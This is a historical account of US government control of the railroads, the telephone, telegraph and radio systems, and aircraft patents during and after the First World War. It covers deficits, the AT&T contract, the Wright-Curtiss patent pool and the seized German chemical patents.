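James C. Davis, who settled the government's railroad accounts, reported the cost to President Calvin Coolidge, who took office in 1923. According to Time, expenses had exceeded receipts by $1,123.5 million over the 26 months of government control. Guaranteeing the railroads' income for six months after their return cost the government another $536 million. The total, about $1.66 billion, is close to the "nearly $1.7 billion" deficit that the economic historian Hugh Rockoff cites. Earlier estimates of the operating loss had risen from about $900 million in 1920 to more than $1.2 billion in 1921, as officials discovered more claims.

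Critics treated the deficit as proof that the government had run the railroads wastefully, and they had some reason to. A company received its standard return whether its line ran well or badly, so nobody gained by controlling costs. Dixon, who defended much of what McAdoo did, thought the guarantee was demoralizing and the labor policy expensive. Hines signed national agreements with several unions between October 1919 and February 1920, after Wilson had said that the railroads would return to private control, and the companies inherited the terms.

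Another common complaint was that the government had hired several hundred thousand unnecessary workers. Employment did rise by about 15 percent between 1916 and 1919, but total hours worked fell slightly because the eight-hour day spread the work among more people.

The defenders argued mainly that costs had risen before revenue did. The 1918 pay raises applied from January 1, but the higher rates brought in money only from June. Dixon attributed all of that year's shortfall, a little over $200 million, to this gap. This gap cannot explain the 1919 shortfall, which was almost twice as large even though the higher rates applied all year. Freight traffic fell by a tenth after the armistice, steel and coal strikes cut it further in the fall of 1919, and costs kept rising.

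Hines chose not to raise rates again. He argued that merchants would use an increase as an excuse to raise their own prices, and that the companies would need a still larger one when they got the railroads back. In 1919 freight rates averaged 35 percent above their 1913 level, while wholesale prices had more than doubled. Part of the deficit was therefore a subsidy from taxpayers to everyone who shipped goods. Rockoff notes that the economist John Maurice Clark left some of the railroad subsidies out of his estimate of what the war cost the country because he regarded them as transfers, which moved money from one group of Americans to another without using up labor or materials.

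Private managers facing the same rising costs did no better after the railroads were returned, which also makes it hard to blame government management for most of the loss. According to the *Memorandum on the Railroad Situation* (1921), the large railroads' net earnings fell from $516 million in 1919 to $62 million in 1920, and running costs rose from 85 to 94 percent of revenue. The comparison is imperfect because the government still ran the lines for the first two months of 1920 and guaranteed their income for the next six. Wages also went up again that year, and the companies did not get higher rates until August.

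In early 1919 the Railroad Administration asked Congress for another $750 million, but a Senate filibuster blocked the request. The agency did not get the money until July. In the meantime it put off paying its bills, called in loans and had the War Department pay it $100 million before the paperwork was ready.

### Were the railroads in equal condition?

The companies claimed a further $768 million, saying the government had let their property run down. The claims were hard to judge because nobody had inspected the railroads or counted their supplies when the government took over.

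The contract let the government meet its duty without an inspection if it spent as much on maintenance each year as the company had averaged in the previous three years, adjusted for changes in prices and wages. The government said this only required comparing accounts. The companies replied that wartime crews were less experienced and got less done in a day, so the same spending, even after adjusting for wages, bought fewer repairs. They wanted to compare the actual condition of the track and cars.

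Hines believed that the government had returned the railroads, as a whole, in as good condition as it had received them. Dixon disagreed, saying that unprejudiced experts generally agreed that the rails, ties, ballast and cars had deteriorated, though the locomotives were in good order. Even so, the companies had a weak legal case. In August 1921 the Interstate Commerce Commission, ruling on the similar terms of the six-month guarantee, rejected any adjustment for less efficient labor. The commission reasoned that the contract would have included such an adjustment if the parties had intended one.

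Most companies that settled early took much less than they had asked for. By July 1921 Davis had settled $226 million in claims for $68 million, or about 30 cents on the dollar. That suggests the companies had inflated their claims for bargaining, though many were also short of cash and may have accepted less to be paid soon.

### Giving the railroads back

A month after the armistice, Wilson told Congress that he had no solution to the railroad question, but that it would be a mistake to return to the old conditions unchanged. McAdoo, who was about to leave office, proposed to keep federal control until January 1924. He argued that the country had tried unified operation only in wartime, and that five years of peace would be a fair test. He said the extension would also let companies plan improvements and keep the question out of the 1920 election.

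Hines supported the plan, but the public did not. According to Financial History, the patriotism that had made people put up with the restrictions faded once the fighting ended. Dixon, who favored more cooperation between railroads, still thought five more years would make the seizure permanent. By then the companies would have owed the government more than they could repay, and their cars and staff would have been too mixed together to separate.

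The railroad unions wanted public ownership. Most of their leaders had opposed it before the war, but by Dixon's reckoning the unions had gained more in the 26 months of federal control than in all their earlier history. Their lawyer, Glenn Plumb, drew up what became known as the Plumb Plan. The government would buy the railroads and lease them to a corporation with 15 directors. The president would appoint five, the managers would choose five and the other employees five. The government and the employees would split any profit equally. If the government's half came to more than 5 percent of revenue in any year, the Interstate Commerce Commission would have to lower rates.

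Plumb did not want civil servants to run the trains, and he expected government operation to fail in a democracy. His plan relied on profit sharing to get workers and managers to cooperate in keeping costs down. Dixon doubted that they would. The plan had almost no influence on Congress, where nearly every other proposal kept private ownership and added regulation.

On December 24, 1919, Wilson announced that the railroads would return to their owners on March 1, whether or not Congress was ready. The House and Senate had passed very different bills, and they agreed on a compromise in February. Wilson signed the Transportation Act on February 28, 1920, a day before federal control ended.

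The act offered to guarantee the companies half their annual standard return for the six months to September 1 if they handed over anything they earned above that amount. Thirty-nine large railroads declined. A separate $300 million fund provided loans for new equipment and maturing debts.

The lasting changes were in regulation. Before the war, the Interstate Commerce Commission had mainly protected shippers from high or unfair rates. Now it also had to set rates that would give the railroads in each region, taken together, a fair return on the value of their property, though no individual company was guaranteed one. Congress set the return at 5.5 percent for the first two years and let the commission add half a percentage point for improvements.

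Rates high enough to keep a weak railroad solvent would give a strong competitor large profits, so Congress required any company that earned more than 6 percent to give half of the excess to a federal fund. The commission would lend this money to railroads or use it to buy equipment for them to lease. The companies' lawyers called this taking property without compensation, while its supporters compared it to an excess-profits tax.

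The act gave the commission control over new railroad stocks and bonds and the power to set minimum rates. The act also created a Railroad Labor Board to handle pay disputes. Congress encouraged mergers, but unlike Parliament a year later, it did not force the companies to combine.

After the railroads returned to private hands, the companies dropped most of the joint terminal operations and went back to competing for passengers. But the government could still bring back wartime methods without another seizure. The Interstate Commerce Commission could now approve the pooling that the attorney general had refused to overlook in 1917. During shortages or congestion, it could also direct the use of cars regardless of which company owned them.

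## Telephone, telegraph and radio under US government control, 1917–1920

The US government took control of radio on April 6, 1917, the day the United States entered the war and almost nine months before it seized the railroads. President Woodrow Wilson acted under the Radio Act of 1912, which let the president close or take control of any station in wartime. The government took over the telephone and telegraph lines seven months after the railroads. Taking them required a new law. Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who ended up in charge of the lines, had wanted them inside the Post Office since 1913.

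### The Navy and radio

*The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) reports that the Navy wanted a radio monopoly before US entry into the war gave it a justification. A House committee let a bill for Navy control die in early 1917. After the United States entered the war, the Navy added more than fifty commercial stations to its own network and closed all the others. Amateurs had to certify that they had lowered their antennas and sealed their equipment.

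No manufacturer could lawfully build the best radio equipment for the Navy, because rival owners held patents on different parts of it. The American Marconi Company had a patent essential to the vacuum tube, a device that amplified weak signals, and AT&T and General Electric controlled other key inventions. Franklin D. Roosevelt, then a senior Navy official, promised that the government would cover any damages its suppliers owed for infringement. In 1918 the Supreme Court rejected the government's claim that an existing law had moved this liability from contractors to the government. Congress then passed a law under which patent holders could sue only the United States for such infringement.

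The Navy went beyond seizure and bought radio companies outright, partly to combine their patents. Ten days after the armistice, Representative Joshua Alexander introduced a bill to make Navy control permanent, with the support of Wilson and Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels. By then the Navy had alienated the large companies and the amateurs, and it was competing with the Post Office, the Army and the Commerce Department for control of radio. The purchases angered Alexander's own committee, which shelved the bill. Congress banned further purchases. One congressman wanted $3 million recovered, and another called for Daniels's impeachment. A second attempt to make Navy control permanent, in July 1919, also failed.

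After Congress refused to create a public monopoly in radio, the Navy helped to create a private one. It did not want radio to return to its previous owners, because it believed that British interests controlled American Marconi. The Navy asked Owen D. Young, General Electric's chief lawyer, to form a new company, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). RCA's charter allowed only US citizens as officers and directors and limited foreigners to 20 percent of the stock. American Marconi transferred all its assets to RCA in exchange for shares. RCA, General Electric and AT&T then licensed their patents to one another, which gave them by contract the freedom that manufacturers had under Roosevelt's wartime promise.

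### Burleson's campaign for the wires

Private companies ran the American telephone system. The largest was AT&T, whose local operating companies made up the Bell System. Thousands of "independents" competed with it or served places it had ignored. By 1907 AT&T had lost about half the market. Its new president, Theodore Vail, began buying competitors, until the Justice Department objected. In the Kingsbury Commitment of December 1913, AT&T promised to stop acquiring companies that competed with it directly, to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, and to let independents connect to its long-distance lines.

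That same month, Postmaster General Albert Burleson recommended that the government own the telegraph and telephone systems. By then the United States was the only major country without a publicly owned telephone system, and Britain had nationalized its system two years earlier. Supporters called the idea "postalization". Vail replied in AT&T's annual report that "all monopolies should be regulated. Government ownership would be an unregulated monopoly" (quoted in American Heritage's *The Business of America*, 2025). Wilson had written that regulation usually worked better than public ownership, and he did not take up Burleson's proposal.

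A bill for permanent government control died in committee in early 1918. In June its sponsor, Representative James Aswell, introduced a resolution for control only during the war. Three cabinet members testified for it before the House committee on July 2, and the Federal Communications Commission's *Control of Telephone Communications* (1937) reprints their testimony. Newton Baker, the secretary of war, did not consider a takeover a military necessity "at this minute", but thought it could become one at any time. When asked how long government control should continue, Daniels answered that "it ought to last forever." Burleson said that nobody should use the war to impose a pet policy. He also predicted that if the government ran the wires as well as it ran the mail, it would probably never give them back.

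The House passed the resolution by 222 votes to 4 after its supporters produced a letter of endorsement from Wilson. The resolution let the president take over the wires whenever he thought it necessary for national security, but only until the proclamation of a ratified peace treaty. Owners could sue if they thought the compensation too low. Congress had presented the power as a precaution, but Wilson used it on July 22, six days after signing the resolution. His proclamation (President of the United States, 1918) covered "each and every telegraph and telephone system" from midnight on July 31.

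### Spies and strikes

Burleson's main arguments to Congress for a takeover were that government control would keep spies from using the lines and prevent a strike that could paralyze much of the system.

Burleson's evidence on secrecy was that General John Pershing, the American commander in France, would not trust even loyal postal workers with information about troop movements. If Pershing was right, only soldiers could make the wires safe. A committee member asked Burleson whether he planned to put telephone workers under military authority, and he would not say. Once he had control, he kept every operator in the same job. The undersea cables to Europe would have been more useful to a spy than a local telephone exchange, yet Burleson did not take them over until November 18, a week after the armistice. The Navy was already censoring the cables under an earlier order, which may explain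 the delay but also suggests that the takeover added little security.

The threat of a strike was more serious, but it came from telegraph workers. A union trying to organize Western Union had called strikes for April and July 1918. It postponed the first for arbitration by the War Labor Board, the federal body that settled wartime labor disputes, and called off the second at the request of the secretary of labor. Wilson had given assurances that he would use the new power only if telegraph workers went on strike, and they were not on strike on July 22. Western Union's president, Newcomb Carlton, told senators that he saw no need to take over the telegraph and even less need to take over the telephone. Carlton had an interest in the outcome, however, and had also said publicly that he would rather have a government takeover than a union.

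Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* likewise finds no specific wartime need that clearly justified taking every telephone company. Baker argued reasonably for having the power ready, but his argument did not explain why Wilson used it six days later.

### The same managers under a new board

On paper, the government had acquired about 53,000 telephone companies, only about a thousand of which took in $10,000 or more a year, but it had nobody to run them. Burleson formed a Wire Control Board with two Post Office colleagues and David J. Lewis, a former congressman who had led the campaign for postalization in the House. On August 1 he issued Bulletin No. 2, which told the companies to carry on as usual. All employees would keep their jobs and report to the same superiors on the same terms.

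Burleson had summoned Vail to Washington at the end of July, and many people expected him to fire the AT&T president. But Vail offered his company's full cooperation and told Burleson to set whatever compensation he liked. Burleson soon came to see him as a friend and confidential adviser. The two men already agreed on the main question, since both wanted a single national telephone system.

In December Burleson handed day-to-day operation to a new board made up entirely of industry executives. Two came from AT&T, one from Western Union and one from the independents. The chairman, Union Bethell, remained an AT&T vice president, and AT&T paid his salary. In March 1919 he added five of AT&T's department heads as the board's staff for the Bell companies. McAdoo had made the men who ran the railroads give up their company positions, but Burleson did not require this of AT&T's executives. According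 to American Heritage, the Post Office in effect hired AT&T to run AT&T's old business. Nathan Kingsbury, another AT&T vice president, later testified that Burleson had not interfered in the company's operations.

The formal power to seize companies had meant little to AT&T, which cooperated. Burleson was much harsher with Clarence Mackay's Commercial Cable Company, which competed with Western Union for messages to Europe. In December 1918 Mackay refused to combine the two companies' cables, so Burleson put Western Union's president in charge of Mackay's cables. When the company continued to resist, Burleson stripped its officers, directors and owners of all authority in March 1919, four months after the armistice with Germany, and appointed a member of the operating board to run it.

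### The AT&T contract

The railroads waited ten months for a final contract. AT&T submitted its own proposal on October 4, 1918, after long talks with Burleson, and he accepted it the next day. Its main terms were these:

- **Interest and dividends.** The government would pay $65.1 million a year, enough to cover the Bell System's interest and its average dividend for 1915–1917. That kept AT&T's dividend at $8 a share.
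- **License fee.** The local Bell companies had been paying AT&T a 4.5 percent fee for patents, telephone instruments, research, and legal and engineering advice. The government would continue to pay it.
- **Depreciation.** Each year the government would set aside 5.72 percent of the book value of most of the system's property, to replace equipment as it wore out or became obsolete. Any money left over would go into new Bell equipment.
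- **Losses.** The government would pay operating expenses, taxes and any damages arising from its control, and would return the system in equivalent condition.

The government based the railroads' standard return on their past earnings, but it based AT&T's guarantee on what the company paid its investors and added generous allowances.

These allowances were also useful to AT&T in its disputes with state and local regulators. In a case over telephone rates in Birmingham, Alabama, the local Bell company claimed depreciation of 5.75 percent, while the city argued for slightly less than 4 percent. Two days after Burleson accepted the contract, the company's lawyer wrote to AT&T's general counsel, N. T. Guernsey, that the federal figure would help. He also wanted the Alabama regulators to mention the government's approval of the license fee in their decision. Another Bell official wrote that the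 company had "every reason to be satisfied".

### Higher rates and a strike

Advocates of public ownership had promised lower telephone rates. Four weeks after taking control, Burleson let companies charge new customers $5 to $15 for a connection, depending on their monthly rate. AT&T had wanted such a charge for years. Burleson justified it as a way to save labor and materials during the war. After the armistice he lowered the charge to $3.50 but kept it, justifying it on commercial grounds instead.

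In January 1919 long-distance rates went up by about 20 percent, with large discounts for calls at night. Burleson set uniform rates for the whole country, as the Post Office did for letters. According to Janson and Yoo, this made callers in big cities subsidize those in rural areas, where service cost more to provide, and state regulators later copied the practice. A Wisconsin regulator told Congress that cities cost more to serve in his state, so uniform rates could overcharge farmers.

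Burleson approved higher local rates in March. Estimates of the value of all the increases range from $40 million to $50 million a year. The lower figure would have raised Bell's revenue by about 12 percent, according to Purple Motes, while consumer prices were rising by 17 percent a year. Telephone service was becoming cheaper relative to other things, but customers noticed the higher bills.

State commissions normally set local rates, and courts in ten states blocked $16 million of the increases. Guernsey helped the Post Office choose a test case and directed the argument behind the scenes, and AT&T also lent the department its general solicitor. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota*, decided on June 2, 1919, the Supreme Court upheld the increases 8–1. The Court held that because the government was operating the lines under Congress's war power, the states could not control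 what it charged, even for calls within a state. Federal control gave AT&T nearly everywhere at once the higher rates it had been seeking state by state.

Telephone and telegraph workers did less well. Burleson had told Congress that government employees should not belong to outside organizations, by which he apparently meant unions. The government had taken over the wires partly to prevent strikes, but in April 1919 telephone operators struck across much of New England. Burleson declared that government employees had no right to strike, and he warned Wilson that meeting the Boston operators' demands nationwide would cost the companies almost $52 million a year. Telegraph operators walked out in June.

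### A $13 million loss

The higher rates did not bring in enough to cover the guarantee. The government owed AT&T about $13 million for the year, of which AT&T waived $4 million to get a quick settlement. Including payments to other companies, the government's total cost was just over $13 million by one count and $14.4 million by another. Either figure was little more than 1 percent of the operating loss on the railroads, which the government held for longer.

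Kingsbury said this was because costs had risen before rates did. AT&T's payroll had grown from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919, and the price of copper had doubled between 1914 and 1917. Janson and Yoo treat the government's failure to control costs as a general warning about public operation. The Federal Communications Commission investigated AT&T in the 1930s and found no evidence that the government had run the system inefficiently. It blamed the contract and the way Burleson had organized control. The commission has the better argument on operations, because AT&T's own managers ran the network throughout. But the government was also at fault, because Burleson had agreed to terms that left the company little reason to save money.

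### The return

The Post Office had assumed it would control the wires for at least three years. In January 1919, however, a House committee recommended returning them by the end of the year, although some members wanted longer. By the final hearings that spring, almost nobody with a stake in the industry wanted federal control to continue. The state commissions had lost their power over rates. A leader of Western Union's employees testified that his members, unlike railroad workers, preferred private management. Aswell publicly apologized for his resolution if it meant higher rates. The telegraph companies had also at first refused to carry a newspaper article attacking Burleson, which fed suspicions of censorship.

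AT&T itself began campaigning for a return to private control in May, and campaigned harder after the Supreme Court ruling. It wanted to keep the new rates for a year. Congress let it keep them for four months, unless state regulators acted sooner, and Wilson signed the law on July 11. Federal control ended at midnight on July 31, 1919, exactly a year after it began and before any peace treaty had been ratified. Burleson still wanted a unified system. He asked Congress to let telephone companies merge with the approval of federal regulators, and two years later Congress largely did so.

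### Did the takeover rebuild AT&T's monopoly?

AT&T's share of the country's telephones rose from about 55 percent in 1913 to 80 percent by 1934. Janson and Yoo argue that one neglected cause was Burleson, who ordered competing companies to plan mergers and approved 34 of them. Historians have often attributed AT&T's recovery to natural monopoly, meaning that the largest telephone company has the lowest costs. But Janson and Yoo cite 1916 data in which the cost per telephone rose with the size of the company. One operator could reach only about 10,000 lines on a switchboard, so a growing city needed more exchanges and expensive lines to connect them.

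The timing gives them some support. Bell's purchases of telephone lines fell after the Kingsbury Commitment, peaked in 1918, and dropped again in 1919 and 1920. But purchases had already jumped in 1917, before the takeover. That year the Justice Department accepted a proposal from the independents that let Bell buy competing lines if it gave up as many elsewhere. Burleson controlled the wires for only the last five months of 1918, and for seven months of 1919, when purchases fell. Some of the mergers he approved were under negotiation before he took control. Many independents wanted to sell, and they later asked for the 1921 law that ended antitrust review of telephone mergers. Burleson probably sped up a consolidation that had already resumed. A single year of control can hardly account for the 80 percent share that AT&T had reached by 1934.

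Janson and Yoo also argue that governments are poorly suited to running industries that change quickly and need constant investment. A government cannot sell shares to investors willing to take a risk, so it has to raise the money from taxes, borrowing or customers. The telephone business needed capital because each new telephone required about $150 of investment. AT&T installed 168,000 in the first three months of 1919, which comes to roughly $25 million.

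The year of federal control did not really test this, however. AT&T continued to finance most of its own expansion, beginning with $48.4 million in bonds dated August 1, 1918, the first day of government control. Burleson discouraged new connections, but wartime shortages of labor and copper would have limited them under any owner. The Post Office also did not have to manage a major change in technology, since AT&T did not start installing automatic switchboards until the 1920s.

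A better test of the technology argument took place in France, where the US Army's Signal Corps built a military telephone network with Bell engineers and equipment. John and Laborie (2019), in *'Circuits of Victory'*, describe how the corps installed vacuum-tube amplifiers on its long-distance lines, their first use on a telephone network outside the United States. The corps had planned to rely on proven equipment until AT&T's chief engineer persuaded it to use the amplifiers. Its operators connected a call in about 12 seconds, compared with 40 to 60 on the French system before the war. The government owned the network and directed its construction, while a private company supplied much of the expertise. Bell's publicists nevertheless cited it as proof that private companies were better than governments at running telephones, and after Burleson's year in charge few Americans disagreed.

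## Aircraft makers and seized patents in the United States, 1917–1919

The US government left American aircraft makers in private hands during the First World War. It pushed them into sharing their inventions by threatening to take their patents, and it directed their work through contracts. However, it confiscated German companies' American patents and licensed many of them to US firms.

### The Wright and Curtiss patents

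Orville and Wilbur Wright balanced their airplane by twisting its wings in opposite directions. They claimed that their 1906 patent covered any mechanism with the same effect. Glenn Curtiss instead used hinged wing flaps called ailerons, which every airplane had by 1915. The Wrights sued him in 1909, and Orville won in 1914, after Wilbur had died. According to *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988), Curtiss's new lawyer, W. Benton Crisp, then had him slightly change how he controlled the ailerons, which forced the Wright company to start a new lawsuit. In 1916 Curtiss obtained a patent of his own.

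According to NASA's *Model Research* (2024), Orville Wright sold his interest, and the patent ended up with the Wright-Martin company, which had paid more than $1 million for it. In December 1916 Wright-Martin told other manufacturers to pay a royalty of 5 percent on each airplane, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. The minimum would have hurt small firms most, because any company with annual sales below $200,000 would have paid more than 5 percent. A company that sold ten airplanes a year would have owed at least $1,000 on each.

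The following month the War and Navy Departments asked the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a government research body, to find a solution. One member proposed compulsory licenses. The committee instead recommended that the government buy the basic patents, and its chairman, Charles Walcott, asked President Wilson for $1 million. *An Act Making appropriations for the naval service* (U.S. Congress, 1917) provided the money on March 4 and allowed the secretaries of war and the navy to use it to secure aircraft patents "by purchase, condemnation, donation, or otherwise". If a patent was in litigation, the seller had to post a bond and repay the government if the courts finally ruled the patent invalid.

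With this money available, Walcott met the manufacturers on March 22 and told them that legal action against the patents was a last resort. He preferred a patent pool like the one in the automobile industry, in which companies licensed one another on fixed terms. The companies were close to a deal when the United States entered the war and its allies began to talk of a tenfold increase in aircraft orders. Royalties that had looked modest in March could now make the patent owners rich, and the talks broke down.

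The committee restarted the talks in June with a limit on what the two owners could collect. *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy* describes a second inducement, the promise of large orders. Wright-Martin and Curtiss accepted the pool that month and soon received contracts worth millions of dollars. The Manufacturers Aircraft Association, which ran the pool, was formed on July 24, 1917, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*. The government did not have to condemn any patents, and Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels thanked the committee for saving the $1 million.

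### The royalty on one airplane

Each company paid $1,000 to join the association and $200 for every airplane it built. In return it could use the other members' patents on aircraft structures, about 130 of them in 1917. Engines were not part of the pool. The association divided the $200 in two stages:

| Recipient | At first | After payments to Wright-Martin ended |
|---|---|---|
| Wright-Martin | $135 | – |
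| Curtiss | $40 | $175 |
| The association | $25 | $25 |

Each owner received payments until they totaled $2 million or its patent expired (1923 for the Wright patent, 1933 for Curtiss's). At $135 an airplane, Wright-Martin would reach the limit after about 14,800 airplanes.

In 1918 the Fisher Body Corporation put the price of an airplane at $6,500. Wright-Martin's original royalty demand would have come to at least $325 on an airplane at that price. Under the patent pool, the company received $135, or about 2 percent. Daniels again raised the possibility of condemning the patents in 1918, and the association cut the royalty by half. If both patent owners' shares were halved, Wright-Martin's fell to about 1 percent of the airplane's price.

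Members could charge one another for a new patent only if a board of three arbitrators found the patent important enough, for example because it performed a function not known before. From 1929 to 1935 the board considered 159 patents, refusing payment for 87 and granting it for 51. The government could also give one company's design to another manufacturer, which then owed the designer 1 percent of the purchase price, up to $50,000 for each model.

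Critics called the pool an "aircraft trust". The Aeronautical Society of America complained to Wilson in August 1917 that the pool would enrich large manufacturers at the expense of small investors. The Justice Department found the agreement legal that October, and later inquiries repeatedly cleared it. NASA concedes that even the pool's defenders could not deny that it favored established companies over lone inventors. The pool lasted until 1975, when the Justice Department reversed its position and got the manufacturers to dissolve it.

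### Had the patents blocked production?

In the usual account, patent lawsuits scared manufacturers away and the government had to step in. Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers, Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015) gives a related version, in which the Wrights and Curtiss put so much effort into fighting each other that they neglected building airplanes. It quotes the historian Tom Crouch, who considers it beyond doubt that the United States had fallen far behind Europe by 1917.

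Katznelson and Howells reject this account in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* (2015). They argue that patents did not block manufacturers in a market where the government was the main buyer, and that officials invented the problem to get the patents cheaply. Oxford University Press' *How the US government invented and exploited the "patent troll" hold-up myth* (2014) summarizes their evidence. The Wrights licensed their patent early and widely, and after winning in court they never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing. He went on to build the leading American aircraft business. The pool paid the Wright patent's owner a royalty of about 1 percent, in the same year that Congress treated 5 percent as fair for a patent owned by an enemy. According to *Patent Wars Sidebar*, Katznelson and Howells also found that production, patenting and investment were all rising before 1917.

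Matt Levy, a former lawyer for a computer industry association, answered them in *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (Patent Progress, 2015). By his account, they had dismissed the $10,000 demand because it appeared only in two government letters that cited no evidence. Levy found the demand in the *New York Times* of December 19, 1916, where the president of Wright-Martin said that companies unable to pay "cannot make good airplanes". A trade paper of the time called the terms practically prohibitive for most American builders.

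Economic theory also gives some reason to expect that separate licensing deals would have been difficult. Bittlingmayer points out that if an airplane is worthless without every one of its patents, each owner can hold out for nearly the whole value of the airplane. Many deals would also have been required, since *n* companies need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 separate agreements to license one another, and the association's eight founding members would have needed 28.

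Wright-Martin did make the demand, as Levy says, but not until December 1916, so it cannot explain why the industry was already so small. A better explanation is that the Army had ordered only 59 airplanes in the previous eight years. In 1916 it ordered 366 and received 64. The threat of lawsuits may have contributed to that shortfall, and the lack of a good American engine also did. A naval officer had told manufacturers that year to "get a motor, no matter what it costs". The pool removed the legal threat in the summer of 1917, but deliveries of combat aircraft were still falling short a year later.

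Katznelson and Howells suspect that the patent pool itself did harm by reducing the reward for inventing. Patenting declined after 1917, and aircraft sales grew little for a decade. They offer the pool's effect on inventors only as a hypothesis, and the end of the war is an obvious alternative explanation, because manufacturers lost their military orders and faced competition from cheap surplus airplanes from Europe.

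### Twenty thousand airplanes

On June 8, 1917, the public learned that the United States would build 20,000 airplanes, a fleet that was supposed to decide the war months before an effective American army could reach Europe. Congress appropriated $640 million for the program on July 24. Before mid-1916, the Army's aviation budget had never exceeded $2.5 million. *An Act To authorize the President to increase temporarily the Signal Corps* (1917) let the president either buy aircraft or manufacture them, and he chose to buy them. The Army could have seized a plant that refused its orders, but the aircraft companies wanted the work.

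The Aircraft Production Board was meant to coordinate them. HistoryCentral's *United States Naval Aviation 1910-1995* dates its creation to May 16, 1917, as an advisory body with a member from each service. Howard Coffin, an automobile engineer, chaired it. In October Congress put the board under the War and Navy Departments. The Signal Corps, which was responsible for military aviation, placed the Army's contracts.

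The board's leaders believed that the car industry could mass-produce aircraft. One industry representative had told the aeronautics committee in 1916 that aircraft problems were "wonderfully simple compared with those of the automobile industry". Fisher Body, which made car bodies in Detroit, took an order for airplanes. So did the new Dayton-Wright company, whose leaders included Charles Kettering, another automobile engineer. Car makers also built the Liberty, a standard engine that was designed for mass production and was supposed to power most of the new aircraft.

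The Army and Navy ordered 22,000 Liberty engines. By April 1918 manufacturers had finished 122 for the Army and 140 for the Navy, and only four had gone overseas, according to a Senate committee report that reached readers abroad through the New Zealand Herald's *American Aircraft* (1918). Results for other orders varied widely. The figures below come from testimony in Government Printing Office's *Abstract of Aircraft Investigation* (1919):

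| Company | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Curtiss | Training airplanes | 2,553 shipped by June 1918 |
| Curtiss | 3,000 Spad fighters | Army canceled the order |
| Curtiss | 2,000 Bristol fighters | First one would not fly; canceled at a loss of about $6.5 million |
| Fisher Body | De Havilland airplanes | About 25 expected in July 1918 instead of 250 |
| Wright-Martin | Hispano-Suiza engines | 2,500 built in the year to July 1918 |

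American companies thus did well with trainers and an established European engine, but badly when they had to adapt a European combat airplane to a new American engine. In August 1918 John D. Ryan, the copper executive who had taken charge of aircraft production in May, agreed with a senator that there was probably no American-made fighter in service anywhere. He also reported that three squadrons with American-built De Havilland bombing and observation aircraft had just gone to the front.

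### Permission and know-how

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention. A license removes that obstacle but does not supply the detailed drawings, tools, materials and experience that a factory needs. After the 1917 patent pool gave manufacturers permission to build almost any American airplane, many of them found that they did not know how to build one.

Dayton-Wright had to work out the design of the De Havilland from a single British sample. Its engineers measured the airplane, made their own drawings and built a copy by hand within three months, according to From Balloons to Drones, a website on air power. Mass production took much longer because the company lacked manufacturing knowledge and suppliers. Fisher Body had an excellent factory, by one witness's account, but nobody in it had built an airplane, and it fell three months behind Dayton-Wright while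 waiting for information. Standard Aircraft in New Jersey had produced nothing on one order by late March 1918 because it had no drawings.

Companies that had drawings were sometimes reluctant to share them. One witness said that Curtiss had asked $75,000 for the plans of its JN-4 trainer. That equaled the patent pool royalties on 375 airplanes. A manager at the Liberty Iron Works testified that Curtiss gave his company bad blueprints, and that the parts it received were so poor it sent them back.

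Even complete drawings, which can be copied like the weights of an AI model, would not have solved every problem, because the Army kept changing what it wanted and few Americans knew enough to judge the changes. William Potter, a government official, blamed the Bristol's failure entirely on a lack of detailed knowledge of aircraft design. He knew of nobody in the country, apart from two foreigners, who could design a successful battle airplane alone. He also could not recruit enough engineers on government salaries.

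Government ownership of the factories would not have produced those engineers either. Charles Nash, a car manufacturer whom Ryan had brought in to run engineering and production, told the Senate that taking over the plants and operating them would be suicidal for the government. Nash had an industrialist's reasons to oppose a takeover, but he did not side with the patent owners. He wanted the country to set aside the licensing agreement, or anything else that got in the way, and build the best airplanes at the best factories.

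### The investigations of 1918

The missing airplanes became a public scandal. A Senate subcommittee began hearings in May 1918 and heard hundreds of witnesses. Bradsher's *Penguins Don't Fly* describes its session with Secretary of War Newton Baker on August 9. Baker could not say whether American forces abroad had any American combat airplanes. He then defended official photographs of "planes at an American aviation field in France". Some of the photographs showed French trainers known as Penguins, whose wings were too short for them to fly.

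The senators reported on August 22 that the program had suffered from delay, waste and a failure to adopt proven European designs. They wanted one person in charge, though they expected large-scale production soon, according to *Waste of Millions Charged in Report*. Six days later Baker made Ryan director of the whole air service.

Wilson had meanwhile asked Charles Evans Hughes, a former Supreme Court justice whom he had beaten in the 1916 election, to investigate the corruption charges. Employees told Hughes that Curtiss had put barbers and bartenders on the payroll and that workers made jewelry boxes on the job. Companies had little reason to prevent this, since many contracts paid their costs plus a profit. Potter agreed when a senator suggested that companies would earn as much from bad work as from first-class work. The standard return had a similar effect on the railroads.

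Other testimony concerned Colonel Edward Deeds, a Dayton businessman who had become one of the Army's main aircraft buyers. One witness said Deeds held stock in Dayton-Wright, and Fisher Body's president testified that Deeds had asked him to place a contract with Dayton-Wright. Hughes singled out Deeds for criticism but cleared the board's civilian members of wrongdoing. He blamed the failure mainly on poor organization and on Signal Corps officers who were not competent to direct the work. Many millions of dollars were wasted, but he did not find that anyone had stolen them.

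The board's defenders later called the program a great achievement, considering that the industry had barely existed in 1917. Their evidence comes mostly from late 1918. Ryan expected factories to build 50 De Havillands a day from October, but the war ended on November 11, before most of those planes could reach the front.

### The German chemical patents

German companies dominated the chemical industry before the war and held many US patents. Under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, the government confiscated 4,706 German-owned US patents, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention*. It licensed 1,246 of them to American firms, which paid royalties. The licenses were nonexclusive, and any genuine American company could apply on equal terms. Most of the licenses date from 1919 to 1922, too late to help in the war.

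Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, used this episode to test whether access to foreign patents makes a country's own inventors more productive. They studied nearly 130,000 chemical inventions. Chemical patenting in the United States rose after the war for many reasons, so they took the increase in patents by American inventors in fields where US firms had received licenses to German patents, and subtracted the increase in chemical fields without licenses. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general boom in chemistry.

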